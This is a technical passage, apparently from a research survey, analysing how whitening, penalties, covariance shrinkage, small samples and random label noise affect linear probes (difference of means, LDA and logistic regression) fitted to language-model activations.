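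If whitening changes the predictions of LDA or logistic regression, some other part of the procedure must depend on the coordinates. It could be a penalty, early stopping, shrinkage of the covariance, or a whitening step that isn't invertible because it drops dimensions. For instance, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) keeps the top 256 of 768 principal components, which hold 99.7% of the variance. The other 0.3% could still help a probe, because variance is a poor guide to what a probe can use. In the example, the second coordinate has only 10% of the within-class variance, yet dropping it lowers the best SNR from 1.41 to 1.

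LDA and unpenalised logistic regression also find the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove this by whitening, which makes both classes spherical and therefore symmetric about the line through their means. The best weights must then lie along that line, and transforming them back to the original coordinates gives Σ⁻¹δ. As printed, the theorem restricts the weights to Euclidean length 1, which would act like an ℓ2 penalty and usually change the direction, but the proof works without this restriction.

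The invariance of logistic regression requires a finite best fit, which doesn't exist when some plane separates the training data perfectly. Gradient descent then keeps lengthening the weight vector while its direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) recall in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. This classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1, where length is Euclidean in the coordinates used for the fit. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a separating plane usually exists, so even a fit without an explicit penalty depends on the inner product.

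Early stopping has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 with the constant already fitted to the share of positives, p, the first step is proportional to p(1 − p)δ. A probe stopped almost immediately is therefore a difference-of-means probe. On whitened data, the first step points along Σ^(−1/2)δ, which corresponds to the LDA weights on raw data.

### The penalty as a choice of inner product

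An ℓ2 penalty adds τ‖w‖² to the average loss, where τ sets its strength. Applying it after whitening is equivalent to adding τwᵀΣw in raw weights, which penalises the variance of the score rather than the squared weights. Holstege and colleagues show that, for centred data, adding a multiple of the average squared score to the loss has the same effect as whitening by Σ_tot, without transforming the data. This makes the method identical to a simple version of spectral decoupling, an earlier method.

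In whitened coordinates, the raw penalty is the sum of v_j²/λ_j, where v_j is the whitened weight and λ_j the variance along principal axis j. In the example, the variances are 9 and 1, so the penalty is v₁²/9 + v₂². For the same change in score per standard deviation, the penalty is nine times as large along the second axis as along the first. The raw penalty thus favours directions in which activations vary a lot.

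When the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero and the average logistic loss is almost linear in them. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is

−p(1 − p)δ·w + τ‖w‖²,

and its minimum is at w = p(1 − p)δ/(2τ), which points along δ. Replacing ‖w‖² by wᵀΣw gives p(1 − p)Σ⁻¹δ/(2τ), which points along the LDA direction. More generally, a strong penalty wᵀPw, with P symmetric and positive definite, leads to P⁻¹δ. Choosing the penalty therefore amounts to choosing the inner product M = P⁻¹ on activations.

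Least squares with an ℓ2 penalty has a closed-form solution, so we can use it to see what happens in between. Its direction is (Σ_tot + τI)⁻¹δ, which by the Sherman–Morrison argument is also the direction of (Σ + τI)⁻¹δ. The table gives the raw weights for the example, rescaled so that the second is 1.

| Penalty τ | Weights | Angle to δ | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 1) | 53° | 1.41 | 0.84 |
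| 1 | (0.60, 1) | 41° | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| 9 | (1.67, 1) | 13° | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Very large | (3, 1) | 0° | 1.10 | 0.78 |

If one whitens first, the weights on raw activations point along (0.33, 1) at every τ, and the penalty changes only their length. The same is true of logistic regression when the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, by the symmetry that Marks and Tegmark use. But if two papers fit logistic regression probes to raw activations without whitening, one with a weak penalty and the other with a strong one, their directions may lie near opposite ends of this table.

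Holstege and colleagues also show what happens when the data has at least as many noise dimensions as examples. If the classes are balanced and the data is whitened with the covariance measured on those same examples, the max-margin classifier is also the difference of means of the whitened data. Its raw weights are the estimated δ multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of the estimated Σ_tot, a substitute for the inverse that ignores directions without variance. A whitened probe therefore has this direction both when the penalty is close to zero and when it is very strong.

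### When the penalty favours a misleading feature

Holstege and colleagues argue that the preference for high-variance directions is harmful when a misleading feature has high variance. In their simulation, the label y is 1 or −1. A core coordinate equals y plus a little noise. A misleading coordinate equals 5a plus noise, where a agrees with y in 90% of training examples and half of test examples. The remaining coordinates contain only noise.

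For the core and misleading coordinates, δ is (2, 8), so a difference-of-means probe relies mainly on the misleading one. But the 10% of examples where a and y disagree give the misleading coordinate a within-class variance of 9.25, compared with 0.01 for the core one. LDA divides each component of δ by the corresponding variance, which gives a weight of 200 to the core coordinate and 0.86 to the misleading one. The whitened max-margin classifier has the same ratio of weights, by a theorem that Holstege and colleagues prove. In their simulations with fewer noise coordinates than examples, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate on the test data when fitted to whitened data, and much less accurate when fitted to raw data.

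This result depends on the exceptions in the training data, where a disagrees with y. Without them, the within-class variance of the misleading coordinate would be only 0.25, and the LDA weights would be 40 for that coordinate and 200 for the other. Since the misleading coordinate is five times as large, both features would contribute equally to the score.

Holstege and colleagues also tested real representations from the last layer of fine-tuned networks. They chose the penalty separately for each preprocessing method from 24 values between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁶, so the differences can't be due to a single badly chosen value. On the Waterbirds photographs, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and 23.6 points over standardisation. Whitening also helped on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading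 feature.

On MultiNLI, a language task in which words like "not" are a misleading clue to contradiction, the difference was not significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature there, and that the task may depend on it. This limits the case for using whitening to correct for misleading clues. If the second coordinate in the example with δ = (3, 1) were misleading, whitening would increase its influence.

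### Covariances from other sources

The table lists probe weights computed from δ with several matrices other than Σ. For each matrix, it also gives a condition under which the weights point along the LDA direction.

| Source of the covariance | Weights | Same direction as LDA if |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class, Σ | Σ⁻¹δ | always |
| Total, Σ_tot | Σ_tot⁻¹δ | always |
| General text corpus, C | C⁻¹δ | C is proportional to Σ or Σ_tot |
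| Within-class variance of each coordinate, D | D⁻¹δ | coordinates are uncorrelated within classes |
| Unembeddings, Cov(γ) | Cov(γ)δ | Cov(γ) is proportional to Σ⁻¹ or Σ_tot⁻¹ |

*A general text corpus* provides plenty of unlabelled data, including variation that a narrow labelled set lacks. Suppose that in deployment the second coordinate has a within-class variance of 9 instead of 1. The weights (1/3, 1), fitted to the narrow set, then have an SNR of only 0.63, compared with 1.05 for the difference of means. A corpus covariance that reflects the deployment variance would give weights proportional to (3, 1) and avoid this loss. However, these weights would have a lower SNR than the narrow-set weights if the monitored inputs turned out to resemble the labelled set. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* uses a separate calibration set in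 this way, but for clustering rather than for a probe.

Standardisation uses per-coordinate variances, usually total rather than within-class ones. In the example with δ = (3, 1), dividing by these variances gives the full LDA direction because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If we describe the same data with axes turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 5, so standardisation rescales them equally and a difference-of-means probe keeps its SNR of 1.10.

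This makes standardisation an odd choice for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where rotating the axes can leave the outputs unchanged. Standardisation does reduce the influence of single coordinates with unusually large variance, but it can also lower accuracy. Going by the figures from Holstege and colleagues, it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing.

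Standardising activations before LDA changes the result only if the covariance estimate is shrunk. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) distinguishes human from model-written text with LDA on standardised activations, and mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity. In raw coordinates, that multiple of the identity becomes a diagonal matrix of per-coordinate variances. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) writes such a mixture as βS + (1 − β)diag(S), where S is the estimated covariance. As β falls from 1 to 0, weights computed with this matrix move from S⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of class means, to the weights of a difference-of-means probe on standardised activations. On unstandardised data, mixing with the identity would move them to δ.

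*The unembedding covariance*, Cov(γ), is the only matrix in the table that multiplies δ without being inverted. Code that inverts it, as if it were a whitening matrix for activations, would compute Cov(γ)⁻¹δ and shrink the directions it should enlarge.

### How far apart the two directions can be

The difference of means and the LDA direction point the same way exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. Braun mentions the simplest case, in which the two classes have the same covariance and spread equally in all directions, so every vector is an eigenvector. The condition can also hold when Σ is very uneven. If Σ is diagonal with variances 9 and 1, for example, δ = (3, 0) and δ = (0, 1) are both eigenvectors, and LDA doesn't change the direction of either.

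For other δ, the unevenness of Σ limits the angle. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and let κ = b/a be the condition number. An inequality that Leonid Kantorovich published in 1948 gives

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ).

To derive it, let u be the whitened difference Σ^(−1/2)δ, rescaled to length 1. The cosine is then 1/√(PQ), with P = uᵀΣu and Q = uᵀΣ⁻¹u. These are averages of λ and of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of Σ, both weighted by the squared components of u. Every eigenvalue lies between a and b, so (λ − a)(λ − b) ≤ 0, and dividing by λ gives

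λ + ab/λ ≤ a + b.

Averaging gives P + abQ ≤ a + b. The left side is at least 2√(abPQ), so √(PQ) ≤ (a + b)/(2√(ab)), and taking the reciprocal gives the bound.

The bound is exact when the whitened difference has equal components along the longest and shortest axes and none along the others. In the example, the whitened difference is (1, 1) and κ is 9, so the bound equals the actual cosine, 6/10, and no other δ could give a larger angle with this Σ.

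The 1/κ bound from *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* is only 0.11 here because its proof bounds the numerator and denominator of the cosine separately. The numerator is smallest when δ lies along the longest axis, and the denominator is largest when δ lies along the shortest, but δ can't lie along both. At κ = 100, the Kantorovich bound is 0.20, which limits the angle to 79 degrees, while the 1/κ bound allows up to 89.4 degrees.

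For real activations, the Kantorovich bound rules out little more than the 1/κ bound does. In the calibration data with 768 dimensions, 256 components held 99.7% of the variance and the other 512 held 0.3%. The average variance in the first group is more than 500 times that in the second, so κ also exceeds 500 and the Kantorovich bound is below 0.09.

Activations on truthfulness data also vary more in some directions than in others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured variance at layer 25 for several tasks. The truth direction accounted for 7.5% of it on average, while a single direction orthogonal to it accounted for 27%. The difference between the LDA direction and δ depends on how δ is divided between high-variance and low-variance directions, which κ doesn't measure.

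The angle is also a poor guide to how much the difference of means loses as a detector. The fraction of LDA's SNR that it retains is

δᵀδ / √(δᵀΣδ · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which has the same lower bound, 2√κ/(1 + κ), but reaches it for a different δ. With variances of 9 and 1, δ = (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.60 with its LDA direction and retains 78% of the SNR. For δ = (1, 1), the two numbers swap. The cosine is 0.78, so the directions are closer together, but the difference of means retains only 60% of the SNR.

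## Estimating the covariance from limited data

The comparisons between LDA and the difference of means so far have used the exact δ and Σ. In practice both come from a sample, and most of the difficulty comes from inverting the estimated Σ, as LDA requires. If a direction has a true variance of 0.1 and a sample variance of 0.01, the estimate is off by only 0.09, but LDA gives the direction ten times the weight it should have.

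### How sampling error spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that no direction differs from any other, and we estimate it from twice as many examples as dimensions. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, each off-diagonal entry of the estimate has a typical error of only 0.011. But there are more than eight million such entries, and together their errors change the eigenvalues a great deal. A theorem that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967 implies that, for large d and n, the sample eigenvalues spread over the range from

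(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

For d/n = 0.5, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance range from 0.086 to 2.91, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Whitening with this estimate stretches some directions 5.8 times as much as others. LDA multiplies δ by the inverse covariance, so sampling error alone makes it weight some directions 34 times as heavily as others.

For normally distributed data, LDA with the true δ and an estimated Σ retains about √(1 − d/n) of the best possible SNR. We can derive this by whitening with the true Σ, which doesn't change LDA's scores. The retained share is then the average of 1/λ over the sample eigenvalues λ, divided by the square root of the average of 1/λ². For large samples, these averages are 1/(1 − d/n) and 1/(1 − d/n)³. LDA keeps 95% of the best possible SNR with ten examples per dimension, 71% with two, and almost none as n falls towards d.

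The estimate of δ also has errors, and LDA magnifies them. For isotropic data with d/n = 0.5, if the best possible probe has an SNR of 2, its AUROC is 0.92. Using the estimated δ as the probe, without estimating Σ, gives 0.88. Estimating Σ as well and fitting LDA gives 0.79.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Subtracting the class means from n activations leaves at most n − 2 independent deviations. With 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the estimated within-class variance is therefore zero in at least 8,094 directions. The matrix is singular, so Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist. Some directions also separate the class means but have no variance within the classes, so their estimated SNR is infinite. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that Fisher's criterion breaks down because of these directions.

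Projecting the training data onto such a direction gives every positive example one score and every negative example another, which is called data piling. There are infinitely many piling directions. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied the one with the greatest distance between the two piles. Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, gives this direction as the pseudo-inverse of the estimated Σ_tot times the estimated δ. Holstege and colleagues obtained the same direction for a max-margin classifier on whitened data.

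Suppose the positive activations are (2.5, 0, 0.1) and (0.5, 0, 0.1), and the negative ones are (−1.5, 1, −0.1) and (−1.5, −1, −0.1). The class means differ by 3 in the first coordinate and by only 0.2 in the third. But the third coordinate doesn't vary within either class, so the maximal data piling direction is (0, 0, 1), which gives the first coordinate no weight. With so few examples, the third coordinate may well be constant within each class only by chance. With 100 examples in 8,192 dimensions, there are always thousands of orthogonal directions along which neither class varies, because there are so few examples.

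The fit would be just as good for wrong labels. If we swap the labels of the second positive and the first negative example, the weights (1, 1, −15) give the new positives a score of exactly 1 and the new negatives exactly −1. Fitting n labels means solving n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns, so when d is at least n − 1, any labelling almost always has an exact solution.

The within-class and total covariance are also no longer interchangeable here. The pseudo-inverse of the estimated Σ gives no weight to directions without within-class variance, so in the example it produces a probe along (1, 0, 0).

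How badly data piling generalises depends on the data. Ahn generated 40 isotropic examples in 50 dimensions, with the class means 10.4 standard deviations apart. The maximal data piling direction was 60.3 degrees from the true direction, and the direction from a support vector machine trained on the raw data was 22.7 degrees from it. For isotropic data, a probe retains a share of the SNR equal to the cosine of this angle, so the first direction retains 50% and the second 92%.

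In another of Ahn's simulations, with n fixed at 50, the error rates of both pseudo-inverse probes peaked when d was almost equal to n and fell for larger d. The fall is partly due to the simulation's design, in which every added coordinate also separates the classes. Still, the peak means that someone with fewer labels than dimensions can make a pseudo-inverse probe worse by collecting more labels, unless they collect enough to bring n well above d.

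Ahn's test on real data used the activity of 5,705 genes in 105 breast cancer patients to predict who survived. The cross-validated error was 50% for maximal data piling, 36% for the difference of means and 28% for a support vector machine. Since 71 of the patients survived, predicting survival for everyone would give an error of 32%. The test is good evidence against maximal data piling, but it doesn't show that the difference of means works.

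Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, explain the problem through the dot products between examples. A linear probe trained from small random weights can generalise only by using these products, which measure how similar a new activation is to each training activation. When the covariance is estimated from no more training examples than there are dimensions, whitening makes those examples orthogonal to one another and equal in length, so every pair looks equally dissimilar.

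If the covariance estimate includes the test examples as well as the training examples, their dot products with the training examples are zero after whitening, and the probe can do no better than chance. Wadia and colleagues confirmed this for linear models on image features. When they whitened using only the training examples, the models still generalised to some extent, but less well than models trained on raw data. They expect whitening to do little harm when n is much larger than d, although for small nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 a gap of 20% remained with ten times as many examples as features.

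### When ignoring correlations does better

A diagonal covariance is an alternative that takes less computation. In classification it is known as naive Bayes because it treats the coordinates as independent within each class. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared it with LDA for two normal classes. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) restates their result as saying that LDA's error rate tends to 1/2, no better than guessing, as d/n grows without limit.

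Their analysis concerns the worst case, and the independence rule can also lose much of the best SNR. Like the difference of means, it is guaranteed to retain at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the best SNR when the means and variances are exact, where κ is now the condition number of the correlation matrix. This guarantee is useful if κ is 5 but nearly worthless if κ is in the thousands, as it may be for activations. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example with known parameters in which naive Bayes has an error rate of 30.9% (an SNR of 1) and LDA has an error rate of 6.7% (an SNR of 3).

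These results suggest, as a rough rule, that if a simpler probe retains a fraction f of the best SNR, LDA overtakes it once √(1 − d/n) exceeds f, or equivalently once n exceeds d/(1 − f²). In the ROAD example, f = 1/3, so LDA needs about 1.1 examples per dimension. In the example with variances of 9 and 1 and δ = (3, 1), the difference of means retained 0.78 of the best SNR, so LDA needs about 2.6. The rule ignores the error in estimating δ, which hurts LDA more than the simpler probe, so LDA actually needs more examples than this.

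### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that sets the weight from the data, without cross-validation.

1. Subtract from each activation the mean of its class. Call the results x₁, …, xₙ and compute Σ̂ = (1/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ.
2. Compute the average variance per direction, m, which is the trace of Σ̂ divided by d.
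3. Compute the shrinkage weight

   α = min(1, (1/n²) Σₖ ‖xₖxₖᵀ − Σ̂‖² / ‖Σ̂ − mI‖²),

   where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.
4. Use the weights w = ((1 − α)Σ̂ + αmI)⁻¹δ.

The numerator in step 3 estimates the sampling error of Σ̂. The denominator measures how far Σ̂ is from isotropic, which includes both real differences in variance and sampling error. When the true covariance is isotropic, the numerator and denominator are about equal, so α is close to 1 and the spurious spread of eigenvalues nearly disappears.

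With α = 1, the covariance is mI and the weights are δ/m, so the probe points along the difference of means. With α = 0 and an invertible Σ̂, the weights are the LDA weights. Values in between give the same direction as least squares with an ℓ2 penalty of τ = αm/(1 − α). Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) show in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* that when Σ̂ is singular, the direction approaches the maximal data piling direction as α approaches 0. In the four-point example, the accidental third coordinate still has ten times the weight of the first at α = 0.01, but the first has six times the weight of the third at α = 0.5.

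How much a given α changes the probe depends on the eigenvalues. Wadia and colleagues studied the same kind of mixture in an optimiser for a convolutional network. They point out that it acts like whitening along directions whose eigenvalues are well above a threshold, here αm/(1 − α), and like no whitening along directions whose eigenvalues are well below it. An intermediate mixture gave a lower test loss than plain gradient descent, which is encouraging for shrinkage, though a convolutional network is very different from a linear probe.

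Suppose activations have 8,192 dimensions, an effective dimensionality of 100 and a roughly normal distribution. The Ledoit–Wolf weight is then about 0.5 for 100 examples and 0.09 for 1,000. Even a weight of 0.09 has a large effect, because it gives almost the same estimated variance to all directions with much less than a tenth of the average variance. Those can be most of the directions when variance is spread this unevenly.

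The Ledoit–Wolf formula minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, which depends mainly on the large eigenvalues. A probe uses the inverse of that matrix, which depends mainly on the small ones. The Ledoit–Wolf weight is a reasonable default, but choosing α by the AUROC on held-out examples measures the probe's performance directly. The best α can be negative. Chang and colleagues prove this for a fixed n and growing d, when a few directions have very large variance, the others have nearly equal variance, and the classes differ in almost all coordinates. Activations fit the condition of a few very large variances better than the condition that the others are nearly equal.

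### A diagonal covariance or a few principal components

If we treat the covariance as diagonal, we divide each entry of δ by the within-class variance of its coordinate, so we only need to estimate d variances. For normal data, each estimate has a relative error of about √(2/n), or 14% with 100 examples, regardless of d. The method therefore works with far fewer examples than dimensions, but like standardisation, it depends on the choice of axes.

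Truncation keeps the k eigenvectors of Σ̂ with the largest eigenvalues, with k well below n, and fits LDA within that subspace. The argument for truncation is that a small sample can determine the leading directions if they have much more variance than the rest. Under the model of Chang and colleagues, only those leading sample eigenvectors meaningfully estimate the true ones. Ahn adds that without such dominant directions, the sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors behave as if the true covariance were isotropic, so truncation would keep nothing useful.

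Truncation discards whatever part of the concept lies outside the k directions. A gentler version keeps the rest of the space but assigns it a single variance λ̄, the average of the remaining eigenvalues:

w = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (uᵢ·δ/λᵢ) uᵢ + (δ − Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (uᵢ·δ) uᵢ)/λ̄,

where uᵢ and λᵢ are the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This probe is LDA in the leading directions and a difference of means in the others. Some experiments with principal components also bear on wrong labels, which the next section takes up.

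### A covariance from unlabelled activations

Estimating Σ_tot requires no labels, so one can use activations from a large amount of unlabelled text, recorded at the same layer and token position, and keep the labelled examples for estimating δ. By the √(1 − d/n) formula, keeping 95% of the SNR in 8,192 dimensions takes about 82,000 independent activations. Neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent, so more of them are needed. With only a few thousand activations, the estimated matrix would be singular, and if they included the test set, the result of Wadia and colleagues would apply.

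This removes the error in the covariance but not the error in δ. With two equal classes and n labelled examples, the estimated δ contains noise with covariance 4Σ/n. The noise is small in directions where activations hardly vary, but whitening makes it equally large in all d directions. The SNR of the resulting probe is about

S²/√(S² + 4d/n),

where S is the best possible SNR. With n = 100, d = 8,192 and S = 2, the AUROC is 0.56, even though Σ is exact and a perfect probe would reach 0.92. To reach an AUROC of 0.9 with these 100 labels, S would have to be about 5.9, at which a perfect probe makes practically no mistakes. For the difference of means, by contrast, the noise in δ affects the score mainly through the few directions with high variance. Shrinkage or truncation can therefore still help when unlabelled data are unlimited, because they also limit the noise from δ.

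### How stable the directions are in language models

By these calculations, a difference of means should vary less from sample to sample than fitted weights do. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used ten topics to choose a layer and divided the other fifteen into halves of seven and eight topics, or 28 and 32 pairs. They estimated a direction from each half, measured the cosine between the two directions, and averaged it over 20 such divisions.

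For Gemma 4 E2B on English, at the last token, the average cosine between the directions from the two halves of the data was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for logistic regression probe weights. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between each half's direction and the direction from unlimited data is roughly the square root of these numbers. The angle between them is then about 22 degrees for the difference of means and about 44 degrees for the probe weights. The difference of means was more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that Said and colleagues could compare, and 17 of the confidence intervals excluded zero.

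The size of the gap depends on how Said and colleagues fitted the probes. They standardised the activations first and used the same penalty strength throughout. A stronger penalty on raw activations would have moved the weights towards the difference of means and probably made them more stable. They also chose each layer for the stability of the difference of means, and didn't repeat the comparison at layers chosen for the probes. They compared the weights by Euclidean cosine instead of by the covariance of the scores, so a cosine of 0.516 may greatly understate how similarly two probes rank new messages.

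In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the bootstrap to check the stability of probes for six moral concepts, such as care and fairness. The study fitted the probes to 2,048-dimensional activations of OLMo-2 1B, using 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences per concept. For each concept and layer, it resampled 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and computed the cosine similarity between the new and original weights. A probe counted as stable if its average similarity was above 0.8. The averages mostly fell between 0.74 and 0.80 in the first six layers, while nearly all concepts had stable probes in the other ten. In the 7B model, probes were stable for 110 of 192 combinations of concept and layer.

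The threshold of 0.8 is too lenient, because each resample shares about 64% of the distinct pairs with the full set. If the 32 activation differences were random vectors with no common direction, they would be nearly orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but a difference of means from a resample would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. For a probe that fits every example exactly, and so is unaffected by repeated pairs, the cosine would be about √0.64, or 0.80. The probes' high accuracy on held-out sentences shows that they found a real signal, but the bootstrap figures are weak evidence about whether new sentences would give the same directions. The comparison by Mehrafarin and Konstas has a milder form of this problem, since any two of its training sets share three quarters of their questions.

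Splitting the data into separate halves avoids the overlap, and the expected cosine between random vectors is zero. Recomputing the directions from a second dataset is a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the moral directions in the 7B model, using differences of means on published vignettes, and the cosines with the original directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. These are above the 0.016 typical of random directions, so the two sets do agree, but weakly. Each concept had only five vignettes, so much of the disagreement could be sampling error.

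Neither a probe's accuracy nor the stability of its direction guarantees the other. In the study by Said and colleagues, probes for Gemma 4 E2B on Yoruba classified 62.5% of messages correctly at a layer where the differences of means from the two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.10. For another model on Yoruba, averaging over all tokens gave a stable direction, with a cosine of 0.943 between halves, but it was nearly the same as the direction for sentence length (cosine 0.997).

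## Labels that are wrong at random

Even with a good covariance estimate, some of a probe's labels may be wrong. Wrong labels can be common, as in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement.

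Random label noise is the simplest case. The chance of an error depends at most on the true class, not on the activation. With unlimited data, random flips don't change the direction of the difference of means or of the LDA probe. With limited data, they make both directions noisier and usually affect LDA much more. Errors that depend on a feature of the text have different effects.

### Why the direction stays the same

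Suppose half the examples are positive and a share ρ of the labels in each class is wrong. The examples labelled positive are then a mixture of true positives (a share 1 − ρ) and true negatives (a share ρ), and the examples labelled negative are the reverse. If the true class means are μ₁ and μ₀, the labelled means differ by

[(1 − ρ)μ₁ + ρμ₀] − [(1 − ρ)μ₀ + ρμ₁] = (1 − 2ρ)δ.

With 30% of the labels wrong, the difference of means is 0.4δ. It is shorter but points the same way.

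The within-class covariance grows, because each labelled class now contains examples from both true classes. The total covariance can't change, since it doesn't involve labels. For classes of equal size it is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, so the within-class covariance computed from the wrong labels is

Σ + ¼δδᵀ − ¼(1 − 2ρ)²δδᵀ = Σ + ρ(1 − ρ)δδᵀ.

By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the LDA weights become

(1 − 2ρ) / (1 + ρ(1 − ρ)S²) · Σ⁻¹δ,

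where S² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is again the square of the best possible SNR. They too are only shorter.

In the earlier example with δ = (3, 1) and variances 9 and 1, flipping 30% of the labels changes the difference of means to (1.2, 0.4) and the covariance to a matrix with rows (10.89, 0.63) and (0.63, 1.21). The LDA weights are then (0.094, 0.282) instead of (0.333, 1), so the second coordinate still has three times the weight of the first.

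The argument uses only means and covariances, so the classes don't have to be normal. They don't have to be equally common either. If a share p of the examples is truly positive and a share q has a positive label, the labelled means differ by

(1 − 2ρ) · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) · δ.

If errors are more common in one class, 1 − 2ρ becomes 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The direction is still right as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

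The result for least squares still holds with an ℓ2 penalty. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, write the penalised weights as (E[xxᵀ] + λI)⁻¹E[yx], where y is 1 or −1 and E denotes an average over the data. The matrix doesn't depend on the labels, and flipping labels with probability ρ multiplies E[yx] by 1 − 2ρ. So every probe on the path from LDA to the difference of means keeps its direction, provided λ stays the same.

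### The threshold can be wrong

A probe that makes yes-or-no decisions also needs a threshold, and random flips can move it a long way. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out the large-sample limit of LDA for two normal classes with the same covariance. The decision boundary stays parallel to the ideal one at every flip rate below 50%. If the classes are equally common, the boundary is also in the right place, a result Cannings et al. credit to Lachenbruch (1966). If one class is more common, then for a given flip rate and given class sizes, the boundary is in the right place at only one value of S.

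Cannings and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the data points are negative and 10% are positive. The activations are two-dimensional, the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the covariance is the identity, so S is 2. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0%. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, LDA's error rate stayed above this optimum however much training data they used. Putting the example into their formula gives LDA a limiting error rate of about 8.6%.

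The loss is significant because always answering "negative" has an error rate of only 10%. The ideal rule calls an example positive when its first coordinate exceeds 1.10. LDA trained on the flipped labels sets this threshold at 2.02, one standard deviation above the mean of the positive class. It catches 16% of the positives, compared with 46% for the ideal rule. Its false-positive rate is also lower, at 0.1% compared with 1.8%. The AUROC is 0.92 for both because they rank the examples in the same order.

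The threshold moves because LDA adds the log-odds of the two classes to its score. Flipping raises the apparent share of positives from 10% to 34%, which changes the log-odds from −2.20 to −0.66. On its own, this would lower the threshold, but the weights also shrink to 0.12 times their correct length. This makes the log-odds count 8.3 times as much, equivalent to −5.53 on the original scale. The midpoint between the labelled means also moves towards the negative class, which adds back 1.50. The total is −4.03 instead of the correct −2.20. For these class sizes and this flip rate, the errors cancel only at an S of about 8.6, where the classes hardly overlap.

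This is fairly easy to repair, because the probe's direction is right and only the threshold needs correcting. A small set of carefully checked labels is enough to choose a new threshold. A developer who wants a fixed false-positive rate can also set the threshold from the scores of harmless traffic, without using the noisy labels.

Cannings and colleagues also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel still approach the best possible error rate when labels are flipped at random. Those classifiers can fit boundaries of almost any shape, so the result doesn't apply to linear probes.

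### Loss functions and flipped labels

For a linear classifier, the loss function matters. Take a positive example with score s. If a share ρ of such examples has the wrong label, the average loss is

(1 − ρ)ℓ(1, s) + ρℓ(−1, s) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(1, s) + ρ[ℓ(1, s) + ℓ(−1, s)].

If the sum in square brackets is the same for every s, flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best classifier doesn't change.

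Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and constants, the only convex loss with this property is 1 − ys, which they call the unhinged loss. The usual hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − ys), stops falling once ys reaches 1. The unhinged loss keeps falling, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. Adding an ℓ2 penalty gives a finite minimum, where the weights are proportional to E[yx]. For balanced classes, or for centred data with any class sizes, this is proportional to the difference of means δ, which is therefore the solution to a loss that random flips can't distort.

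The logistic and hinge losses lack this property. In 2010, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio constructed a dataset on which minimizing any of a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, gives a linear classifier that does no better than guessing once some labels are flipped at random. The version that van Rooyen and colleagues used has three kinds of example, all positive. A quarter are at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.5, 2.5) and half at (0.5, −0.5). With correct labels, the average is (0.625, 0.375), and using it as the weights gives every example a positive score. Random flips shorten this average but don't change its direction.

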